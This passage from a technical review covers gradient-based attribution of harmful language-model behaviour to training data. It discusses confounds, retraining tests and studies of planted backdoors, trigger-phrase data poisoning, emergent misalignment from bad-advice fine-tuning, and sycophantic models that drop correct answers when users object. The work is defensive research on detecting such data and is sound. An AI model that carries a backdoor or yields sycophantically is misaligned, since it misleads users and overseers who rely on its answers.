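Chang and colleagues measured this kind of effect by taking one training step on each of a method's top-ranked texts. Texts from their gradient method raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for texts from a keyword search, even though the keyword search was much better at finding texts that state the fact. Similarly, medical advice of any quality might make a harmful medical answer more probable by making medical language more probable.

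Subtracting the score for a matched safe answer should cancel most of this, but it doesn't always leave a usable signal. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the idea on four grammatical constructions, using sentence pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They removed the sentences containing each construction from the training data, retrained, and used only the pairs that the full model got right and the retrained model got wrong. The correct sentence's score minus the incorrect one's was usually higher, on average, for the removed sentences than for other training sentences. The exceptions included plain gradient cosine on two of the four constructions. This is worrying for a test of whole datasets, because the responsible data was known and its average score still didn't stand out in those cases. However, the models were small, and each was trained with only one seed.

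Another way to reduce the effect of wording is to avoid target answers altogether. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that scores for a single target answer favour training data with similar wording. They replace the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model, such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer for the prompt $x$, and $v$ is the direction that represents the concept, the target gradient is

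$$\nabla_\theta \left(v \cdot a(x)\right) = J(x)^\top v$$

where $J(x)$ contains the slopes of the activations with respect to the parameters. This removes the loss on any particular wording of a harmful answer. But $J(x)$ still depends on the prompt, so medical prompts can still overlap with medical data. The direction $v$ can also include unwanted features if the examples used to find it differed in more than the concept.

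Language should act as a confound in much the same way. If the candidate data is in German and the control data in English, the gradient of a target with German answers will overlap more with the candidate data's gradient, whether or not that data is harmful. Kim and colleagues used only English benchmarks, so their experiment doesn't show how large this effect is compared with that of format. Using the same language in both datasets would guard against the language effect. Repeating the test with translated target prompts would then show whether the result depends on the target's language.

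### Response length

A dot product can favour short or long answers, depending on how we combine the gradients of their tokens. Chang and colleagues added up the gradients of all the tokens in a text, so longer texts tended to have larger gradients. In a search of 365 million web texts, ranking by dot product often returned long, irrelevant ones. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.003, compared with 0.252 for cosine similarity.

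Fine-tuning usually averages the gradient over tokens, which reverses the bias and favours short answers. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that the norm of the averaged gradient falls roughly as $1/\log T$ for answers of $T$ tokens. *LearnAlign* (2025) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where selecting data by unscaled gradients gave much shorter answers and worse performance.

*LESS* gives a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of a common part of length 1, set by something like the answer's topic, and independent noise of length 3. Averaging over $T$ tokens shrinks the noise but not the common part, so the averaged gradient has a typical length of $\sqrt{1 + 9/T}$.

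| Tokens in the answer | Typical gradient length | Cosine with the common part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise in neighbouring tokens is independent, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But the model helps explain why length affects either choice of score. The average dot product with the target is the same at every length, because the noise is as likely to raise it as to lower it, but individual short answers have more variable scores, so they fill both ends of a ranking. Cosine instead gives long answers a higher score when the common part agrees with the target.

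Cosine similarity can also favour very short texts. In Sindlinger and colleagues' search for facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling each gradient to length one, which gives a single mention of a city more weight in a very short text.

The length of the *target* answers also matters. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) compared seven target tasks and found that training data tended to have higher average influence on tasks with shorter answers. The correlation was −0.77 across six of the tasks, but the seventh didn't fit the pattern, and across individual examples the correlation was only −0.08. This evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to compare raw scores between behaviours. A dataset could score higher for rudeness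 than for dangerous advice just because the rude target answers are shorter.

### Loss size

Examples to which the model assigns low probability tend to have large gradients, so a few of them can dominate a dataset's mean. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey shows a similar problem in linear regression, where one outlier can ruin a fitted line. The other points follow $y = 2x$, and the outlier is at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. The line $y = 2x$ predicts 10 at $x = 5$, so the error is 8.8, and with a loss of half the squared error the gradient for the slope is 5 × 8.8 = 44. A typical point at $x = 2$ with an error of 0.1 has a gradient of 0.2. It would take 220 such points, all with gradients of the opposite sign, to balance the outlier.

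A few garbled or mislabelled answers may contribute much of the mean gradient, even though cross-entropy bounds the error at the model's output. One can check by removing the 1% of examples with the largest gradient norms and recomputing the score. If the sign changes, the result reflects those examples and not the dataset as a whole.

A difference in loss between the two datasets can distort the comparison more subtly, by changing the lengths of their gradients. Suppose both gradients have a cosine of 0.02 with the target gradient because of something the datasets share, such as an assistant's writing style. If the model has a higher loss on the candidate data's harmful advice than on the control's sound advice, the candidate gradient might have length 1.5 and the control gradient length 1. With a target gradient of length 1, the scores are 0.03 and 0.02, so the candidate data scores 50%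 higher even though its gradient is no better aligned with the target.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the claim. A plain gradient step on the candidate data would lower the target loss more because the step is longer, but an optimiser such as Adam would largely remove that difference in length when training on each dataset separately. To separate size from direction, we can score the data with and without scaling the gradients to length one, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do when they compare GAS with TracInCP. A difference that appears only in the unscaled scores is probably due to size.

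### Gradient size and fluency in BehaviorTrace

*BehaviorTrace*, Nautiyal's set of tests for attribution methods, shows how far a score can get without any information about the behaviour. It uses the planted word described earlier, for which the cause is known:

1. Fine-tune a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 200 steps on ten examples that answer "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so that it already has some tendency to produce the word.
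2. Train it for another 1,000 steps with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt (four here) and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable.
3. During the first 200 of those steps, make a random half of the answers eligible for a bonus, and give it to eligible answers that contain QZXBT.
4. Use each attribution method to look for the answers that received the bonus.

Nautiyal also checked that rewarded answers of this kind can cause the behaviour. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the bonus applied throughout training, retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the rate of QZXBT on test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers at random had no effect. In the first run the rate was still about 65%, which Nautiyal attributes to the initial fine-tuning, so the rewarded answers caused only part of the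 behaviour.

The table shows each method's *precision*, the fraction of its top-ranked answers that had received the bonus. Each method selected the same number of answers as had received the bonus.

| Ranking | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine or dot product with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style score | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
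| Gradient length alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient length worked best in two of the three runs. If the table left out that ranking, a precision of 0.4 against a chance level of 0.09 would look like a success.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and divides the difference by the group's spread. If all four answers in a group get the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the gradient. Giving some answers a bonus creates differences in reward, so steps with bonuses tend to have longer gradients.

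The target could also add little. Nautiyal stored only one gradient per training step, so all 16 answers in a step received the same score, whether or not they had earned the bonus. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have reached a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58. When Nautiyal restricted the comparison to early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method, including a random ranking, came within about 0.03 of chance.

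In a further experiment, Nautiyal generated new answers from the checkpoint at step 100, computed a separate gradient for each, and tested whether the scores could distinguish answers that contained QZXBT from others in the same group. By then 82–93% of answers contained the word, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. *Fluency*, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, is therefore a good predictor of whether the word is present. The table gives the AUCs from one set of 882 pairs in run 2.

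| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.724 |
| Gradient length | 0.721 |
| Directional score (GAS) | 0.669 |
| Plain cosine | 0.652 |

In the run where the planted word was least common at that checkpoint, fluency, which doesn't require a gradient, did better than both scores that used the target. In the other two runs, where nearly all answers contained the word, fluency reached AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.80.

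Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could linearly predict within a group. The directional score had AUCs of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, while gradient length had 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. So only gradient length was above chance in run 0, direction looked better in run 1, and both were above chance in run 2.

The result changed again with new answers from the same checkpoints. Across five sets of answers, the directional AUCs were 0.486 and 0.446 for run 0, 0.624 and 0.526 for run 1, and 0.629 for run 2. Their mean is 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.04 if we treat the sets as independent, so together they are compatible with either chance or a weak effect. The confidence interval for the last set excluded 0.5, so someone who had seen only that set could have reported that the gradient's direction reveals the behaviour.

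The experiment covers only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one planted word and one reinforcement-learning method, and it analyses single answers at only one checkpoint. The link between bonuses and gradient length comes from the way GRPO scales rewards, so it wouldn't arise in the same way in supervised fine-tuning. A planted word is also an odd thing to search for with gradients, because an ordinary text search would find nearly all the responsible answers.

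Still, the two baselines are worth copying because they take almost no extra work. We can compute the AUC between candidate and control examples for gradient length and for mean log-probability, then compare both with the targeted score's AUC. This comparison would have been useful for the Mistral model that Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code. If the model's lower loss on examples it had already seen separated the two sets with an AUC close to 0.865, the result would be much weaker evidence of a link with harm.

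### What does a matched control dataset remove?

A control dataset cancels only the effects of features it shares with the candidate data, so it corrects for some of these confounds better than others.

| Confound | Symptom | Control | Does a matched control dataset remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Unrelated data also scores above zero | Subtract the control data's mean gradient | Yes |
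| Answer format | The score changes when the same content has a new format | Vary format and harmfulness independently | Yes, if formats match |
| Topic and wording | Top examples share words or a template with the target | Use new topics and several templates | Mostly |
| Language | The score changes after translation | Use one language, then translate the target | Yes, if languages match |
| Response length | Scores vary with the number of tokens | Compare answers of similar length | Yes, if the whole distribution matches |
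| Loss size | A few examples supply most of the mean gradient | Drop the longest gradients; scale the rest to length one | No |
| Gradient size | Gradient length separates the datasets without a target | Report gradient length as a baseline | No |
| Fluency | Mean log-probability separates the datasets | Report it as a baseline; compare answers with similar values | No |

Matching answers on visible features does not match them on loss, gradient size or fluency, because these depend on the model as well as the text. Two answers can have the same length, format and topic while the model assigns one a much lower probability. We could also match on probability by keeping only harmful and sound answers that are equally likely under the model. But if the model assigns low probability to most harmful answers, this would discard most of the candidate data, perhaps including the examples with the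 strongest effect. Reporting the result with and without this matching is better than relying on the matched subset alone.

A control dataset also can't remove the effect of features that are part of how the suspected property is expressed. Bad advice may be blunter or more confident than good advice, and insecure code may be simpler because it leaves out checks. If the target is built from blunt harmful answers, its gradient could overlap with the data's because both reflect bluntness. One way to test this is to build a second target from harmless answers by subtracting the gradient of polite ones from the gradient of blunt ones. If the candidate data's overlap with this target exceeds the control's by a similar proportion as before, bluntness could explain much of the original result.

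Using more than one control dataset also helps, because each leaves different confounds. A difference from the secure-code set could come from the style of the code, and one from the educational set could come from the wording of the requests. A positive difference against both would be hard to attribute to either feature alone.

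## What would show that the data caused the behaviour?

Even if a gradient difference remains after all these controls, it describes only a small training step. Showing that the data caused the trained model's behaviour requires comparing that model with the one that different training would have produced. The training could be changed in several ways, and different changes can lead to opposite conclusions.

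Write $f(\theta)$ for how much of the target behaviour a model shows, and $\bar f(D)$ for its average over random seeds after training on the dataset $D$. Suppose the candidate data $S$ is part of $D$. Then "the data caused the behaviour" could mean that any of these differences is positive:

| Counterfactual | Difference | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One step on the data, before training | $f(\theta_0 - \eta g_S) - f(\theta_0)$ | $+4\eta$ |
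| One more step, after training | $f(\theta - \eta g_S) - f(\theta)$ | $-\eta$ |
| Remove the data and retrain | $\bar f(D) - \bar f(D \setminus S)$ | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Replace it with matched data $S'$ | $\bar f(D) - \bar f((D \setminus S) \cup S')$ | 5 − 3 = +2 |
| Edit its responses, giving $\tilde S$ | $\bar f(D) - \bar f((D \setminus S) \cup \tilde S)$ | 5 − 4 = +1 |

In the example, the model has one parameter, which measures how harmful its advice is and starts at 0. Each training example has a squared loss that pulls the parameter toward some value, and training ends with the parameter at the average of those values. The candidate data makes up half of the training data and pulls toward 4. The other half pulls toward 6, so the parameter ends at 5. The matched control data pulls toward 0. The edited responses, which give sound advice but keep the blunt tone of the originals, pull toward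 2.

Removal gives a negative value because the candidate data is harmful but less harmful than the remaining data, which gets more weight after the removal. This change in weighting also happens in real experiments. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Removing some of the web text improved arithmetic performance, but it also raised arithmetic's share of the data from 50% to 57%, so the improvement doesn't show that web text was harmful.

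Removing a dataset is the right comparison for deciding whether to drop it from a mixture. Replacing or editing the data is a better way to test whether its *harmfulness* is responsible for the behaviour, because the model still trains on the same amount of similar material. OpenAI's comparison of correct and insecure answers to the same coding requests is an example of editing.

### Exact answers that disagree

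Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that attribution methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities, not only because they approximate badly. They say an example's influence is undefined until we specify the measure of behaviour, the change to the data, and the training process that produces a new model from the changed data.

They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images. Its loss has a single minimum, so they could compute each quantity accurately. The table compares rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

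| Quantities compared | Kendall's τ | Same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss and change in the correct class's logit | 0.41 | 57% |
| Removing an example and giving it slightly more weight | 0.98 | 78% |
| One training step and five | 0.96 | 99% |
| One training step and an influence function | 0.04 | 52% |

The influence function and the single step gave different signs almost half the time, although neither was a crude approximation. In the second row, the two rankings were nearly identical, yet more than a fifth of the signs differed, as they would if one set of scores were shifted by a constant. A test whose result is a sign can therefore be unreliable even when the rankings agree.

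Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations and multiple-choice answers. In one experiment, they gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation copied from a different question. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is about 0.1 here for a random ranking. Targets built from the final answer's logit, or from its margin over the best alternative, scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, while the loss on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding the mismatched explanations, where plain gradient similarity scored 0.596 with that loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

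Li and colleagues' second experiment planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase in one context was paired with a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the same phrase in a different context and kept the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new prompts with the trigger in the first context. For each method, they then removed the 500 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

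| Ranking | Target | AUPRC | Share of the poison removed | Attack rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.105 | 11% | 81% |
| Gradient length | none | 0.115 | 9% | 81% |
| Gradient similarity | loss on the response | 0.092 | 12% | 81% |
| Gradient similarity | answer logit | 0.221 | 22% | 80% |
| TracIn | loss on the response | 0.481 | 50% | 56% |
| TracIn | answer logit | 0.872 | 84% | 5% |
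| Known poison | none | – | 100% | 5% |

Gradient similarity at the finished model did slightly worse than a random ranking when its target was the usual loss. Using the answer logit as the target roughly doubled its score, but retraining barely changed the attack rate. TracIn, which also uses gradients from earlier checkpoints, did far better, and gradient length can't explain its success as it could in Nautiyal's experiment. But TracIn had almost no advantage on a Llama model that had learnt the backdoor less reliably, where it scored 0.46 with the answer logit and gradient similarity scored 0.45.

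### When either of two examples is enough

In the fourth row of that table, removing 22% of the poison lowered the attack rate by only about one percentage point, because the remaining poison was enough to teach the backdoor almost as well. Removing all the poison lowered the rate by 76 points, so if every poisoned example had contributed equally and the contributions had added up, removing 22% would have lowered it by about 17 points.

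Two identical examples are enough to reproduce this. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and shows the behaviour whenever $\theta$ is above 0.5. Each example has the training loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, and the target loss is $-\theta$. Training runs for ten steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25, summing the gradients of the examples present.

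| Training data | Final $\theta$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | $1 - 0.5^{10} = 0.999$ | present |
| One copy | $1 - 0.75^{10} = 0.944$ | present |
| Neither | 0 | absent |

At the start, each copy's training gradient is −1 and the target gradient is −1, so each copy has an inner product of +1. Removing either copy alone leaves the behaviour in place, but removing both eliminates it. Someone who removed only one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that the pair had nothing to do with the behaviour. Over the ten steps, TracIn gives each copy a score of 0.4995, half of the total change in $\theta$.

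Two examples can also have a smaller joint effect than the sum of their separate effects. If the behaviour appears only when both are present, removing either one eliminates it, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. Related examples seem more often to have a joint effect larger than the sum, in line with the large group effects that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe.

### What do influence functions estimate in a deep network?

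Deep networks rarely meet the classical influence function's assumption that training has reached a single minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified a different quantity that the damped version estimates, the *proximal Bregman response function*. Starting from the finished model $\theta^s$, we change the weight of the example $z$ by $\varepsilon$ and look for the parameters that minimise

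$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon L(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

Here $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ differs from the finished model's output. The last term penalises changes to the parameters. The influence function estimates how the solution changes with $\varepsilon$, so it describes a local adjustment that fits $z$ slightly better or worse while changing everything else as little as possible. It does not describe what would have happened if training had never included $z$.

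In the example with two copies, the finished model fits both almost perfectly, so their gradients and influence scores are close to zero. Each score is roughly right for the effect of removing one copy, but their sum would badly underestimate the effect of removing both.

### Following the weights through a whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the effect of an example's weight on the finished model exactly, for small changes in weight. They fix the initialisation, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the final model depends only on the weights $w_i$ of the training examples. They then differentiate through the entire run. For plain gradient descent the method works backwards from the last step:

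1. Start with the target gradient at the finished model, $\delta_T = \nabla L_b(\theta_T)$.
2. At each earlier step, compute $\delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_{t+1}$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss on that step's batch. This accounts for the way later training amplifies or undoes an earlier change.
3. For each example in the batch, record $-\eta\, g_i(\theta_t) \cdot \delta_{t+1}$, and add these values over the run to get $\partial L_b(\theta_T) / \partial w_i$.

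TracIn has the same form, except that it uses the target gradient at $\theta_t$ in place of $\delta_{t+1}$ and so ignores how later steps alter the change. In the example with two copies, each later step halves the effect of an earlier one. MAGIC therefore gives each copy an effect of 0.005 on $\theta$, while TracIn gives 0.4995. MAGIC's derivative is exact, but it describes only small changes in a copy's weight. Removing one copy lowers $\theta$ by 0.055 and removing both lowers it by 0.999, whereas the derivative predicts 0.005 and 0.01.

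MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as a training run for each quantity measured. That is a lot for a thousand separate test questions but manageable for one behaviour, because the mean target loss over all the prompts is a single quantity. The quantity must be differentiable, so MAGIC predicts a change in loss and not in the rate of sampled harmful answers. The training procedure must also be *smooth*, meaning that small changes in the weights have steady effects, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard procedures are not.

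### How well do scores predict retraining?

The usual measure is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined in *TRAK* (2023). To compute it, we draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain on each, and measure the target loss. We also predict the loss for each subset by adding up its examples' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses, averaged over the test cases. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

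Early results were poor. In Park and colleagues' tests on three image datasets and one language dataset, TracIn's LDS ranged from 0.008 to 0.077 and TRAK's from 0.19 to 0.42. The scores were low partly because training runs vary randomly, which no attribution score could predict. If the choice of subset contributes a variance of 1 to the measured loss and the random seed contributes 9, even a perfect predictor of the average would have an ordinary correlation of only $\sqrt{1/10} = 0.32$ with single runs. Averaging ten runs per subset raises this to 0.73. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, found higher scores when they retrained each subset with more seeds, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for the noise.

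MAGIC avoids the problem by predicting one fixed run. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets from the instruction data for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the losses measured after retraining, while the existing methods they tested did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as more data was dropped, up to 20%, which matters because testing a whole candidate dataset usually means removing much more than 1%.

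The method can also fail over long runs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, which trained models from scratch, 45% of the scores overflowed over a run of 30,518 steps, and a version that limited their growth had an LDS of only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps, the larger model's LDS was 0.86 to 0.99, while the dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same retrained models. Even the accurate rankings didn't transfer between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, where rankings of the same blocks of text had correlations of at most 0.09.

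A high LDS is also weaker evidence than it looks for a claim about a dataset. LDS depends only on ranks, so the scores can all have the wrong sign and still rank the subsets perfectly. It also adds up individual scores, so it can't represent redundancy between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model of the data's joint effects. Its direct predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with retraining results, but its LDS was only 0.39.

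Lee and colleagues found that worked examples of arithmetic mattered even though their mean score was near zero. These examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful training blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. The worked examples shared the test's format, which may account for much of their importance.

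### Causes spread thinly over a dataset

Sometimes no small group of examples causes the behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rate of this behaviour rose from 12% to 32% during DPO training on about 260,000 pairs of answers. Only 11 of those pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the behaviour.

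In half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to objections. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped gave 0.6%. Swapping reverses the push, so the gap overstates the data's effect relative to neutral data. But Blank and colleagues also trained on answers from other pairs of models, and across 15 such pairs, the models' relative sycophancy explained 76% of the variance in the result. This is good evidence that which model wrote the answers affects the behaviour, even though the answers look innocuous.

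Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that an activation-based method ranked highest, however, did not reduce the behaviour. That alone is weak evidence against the method, since training on a random 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. A fairer test used only 25,000 training pairs. With OLMo's own settings, the 25,000 pairs that a second method ranked as most sycophantic had no more effect than a random 25,000. Neither method used gradient inner products, so a gradient ranking might do better, but the pairs may differ little in how much they contribute to the behaviour.

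When every example pushes the model slightly toward the target behaviour, the mean gradient is more useful than a ranking of examples. Suppose every training gradient has a part of length 0.01 along the target gradient, plus independent noise of length 1 at right angles to it. Each example has a cosine of about 0.01 with the target gradient, so no example stands out. Averaging 10,000 gradients shrinks the noise to a length of about 0.01 but leaves the common part unchanged, which raises the cosine to about 0.71. Control data is still necessary, because the common part might occur in any dataset.

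*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) gives some direct evidence that such common directions matter. Rosser split the gradients of 5,000 instruction examples into directions shared by groups of similar examples, then moved the model's weights along five of them. Moving along one direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. This shows the effect of deliberately moving the weights along that direction, but it doesn't show that ordinary training moved them that far.

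The training objective is also part of the cause. When Blank and colleagues trained on the preferred answers alone, with supervised fine-tuning, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did under DPO. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that supervised and preference data contain similar amounts of sycophancy per example, as measured by the model's activations. The two findings are compatible, because activations on a text don't measure what a model will learn from it under a particular objective.

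### A sound retraining test

Suppose the candidate data is 1,000 of the 6,000 examples in a fine-tuning set. A good test would go as follows:

1. **Choose the counterfactual in advance.** Fix the measure of behaviour, and the result that would count against the claim.
2. **Train on several versions of the data.** Use the full set, the set without the candidate data, the set without 1,000 random examples, and the set with 1,000 matched control examples in place of the candidate data. Draw the random examples from the whole set, so that the candidate data's share stays about the same, and match the number of tokens removed.
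3. **Keep the number of steps equal.** At sixteen examples per step, one pass takes 375 steps for 6,000 examples but only 313 for 5,000. Continuing to 375 steps repeats some examples, which is another reason to compare with random removal, where the same repetition occurs.
4. **Repeat every version with several seeds.** Use the same seeds for each version, and match the data order as closely as the changes allow.
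5. **Sample answers to held-out prompts.** Hide from the judge which model wrote each answer, and test general ability too, since a damaged model may give less harmful advice only because it gives less coherent advice.
6. **Remove the candidate data in stages.** Removing 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of it can reveal redundancy that a single partial removal would miss.

If the candidate data is the entire fine-tuning set, removing it leaves the original model, so the main comparison is with a model fine-tuned on matched control data instead.

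Lee and colleagues' test of worked examples followed much of this design. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks in every version, trained each version for the same number of steps, and trained three models per version. Three models may be too few to detect a subtler effect. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 6.3 points even with five independent runs per version.

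Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment shows how misleading a single run could be. They used LESS, with the loss on the response, to rank the training examples. Removing the highest-ranked examples removed 11% of the poisoned ones, about the same as random removal. The attack rate then fell to 62% on average, with a spread of 29 points over three seeds, but it stayed at 81% after random removal, with almost no spread. One run that failed to learn the backdoor would be enough to produce those figures, and anyone who trained only that model would have credited LESS with finding the cause.

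## What happened when models were retrained on data chosen by gradient score?

If a gradient ranking is accurate, removing its highest-ranked examples should reduce the target behaviour more than removing random ones. In studies from 2024 to late 2026, this usually held for harmful behaviour in language models. But the size of the effect varied a lot, and a text classifier or an activation-based score sometimes did about as well.

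### A hundred harmless examples

He and colleagues tested their ranking by training on the examples it selected. They removed harmful requests from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 100 of the remaining examples. They then gave the model 520 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5, and it was 0% before fine-tuning. The table gives means over five seeds.

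| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 with activations most like those of harmful examples | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The 71% comes from ranking by activations, although Reddy and colleagues later cite it as a gradient result. Ranking by gradients gave 66.5% on Alpaca, about the same as the 65.8% that He and colleagues got by training on 100 openly harmful examples. On Dolly, the gradient ranking did better than the activation ranking, but its result had a standard deviation of 17 points across seeds.

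Many of the selected examples were lists. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, about four-fifths of the increase that gradient selection produced. They suggest that training on lists may lead the model to start its answers with something like "1." instead of an apology.

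Training on the selected examples did make the model comply with harmful requests. But much of the effect probably came from their format, and a retraining test that changes format and content together can't separate the two. Some evidence suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. He and colleagues also ranked school maths problems, which vary less in format. Training on the 100 highest-scoring problems gave an attack success rate of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random problems and 19.4% for the lowest-scoring ones, while accuracy on new maths problems hardly differed.

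### When every example is harmful

Paulo and colleagues tested whether some examples misalign a model more than others when every example in the dataset is bad advice. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They scored each example against a target built from judged answers, removed a fifth of the data, and retrained twelve times for each condition. For comparison, they also ranked the examples by the log-probability that WildGuard, an open classifier for harmful requests and answers, gave its "unsafe" label.

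| Data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the least influential fifth changed the rate about twice as much as removing the most influential fifth. Removing the most influential fifth could have had a small effect because the data is redundant and thousands of bad examples remain. Even a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, misaligned the model slightly more than the whole dataset did.

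Training on only part of the data produced larger differences. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal bins and trained a separate model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential bin than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the least influential bin. The rate rose across the whole range of bins, though not at every step. This trend is better evidence for the scores than the removal results alone, which could have come from a few extreme examples at each end.

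Fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring 5% of examples still raised the misalignment rate from less than 5% to about 20%, compared with up to 60% for the highest-scoring 5%. Only the bottom 1% (59 examples) barely raised the rate when Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run. The top 1%, repeated in the same way, reproduced most of the full dataset's effect.

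It is less clear what makes an example influential. One of the highest-ranked answers advises a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the lowest-ranked tells an engineer with 14 years of experience, who asked for advanced courses, to take a beginner's course on scrum, a method of managing software projects. Both are bad advice, but someone could give the second in good faith. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other properties. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

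This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Wang and colleagues at OpenAI that subtly wrong answers misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than cartoonishly wrong ones. The two studies used different models and datasets, and Wang and colleagues compared whole datasets rather than examples within a dataset.

Part of the ranking may reflect how well each example teaches bad career advice. After training on the least influential fifth of the data, the model gave bad answers to career questions slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of it. A model that has learnt this narrow task less well has less to generalise from.

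Paulo and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Ranking the examples by training loss or by length predicted little or nothing about misalignment after retraining, and keeping the number of training steps constant barely changed the results. They don't report results for gradient length, which was a strong baseline in Nautiyal's experiment. However, their cosine score ignores gradient length, and it did nearly as well as the EK-FAC influence function on all three bad-advice datasets.

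All these gradients come from the end of training, so the experiment explains misalignment after the fact rather than predicting it. Every example was in the training set, so this experiment avoids the comparison between seen and unseen code that complicates the insecure-code AUCs. The target questions overlapped with the evaluation questions, but the split check described earlier suggests the overlap had little effect.

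### Do scores from one model work for another?

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test with cosine scores on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every case, removing the most influential fifth of the training data left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth.

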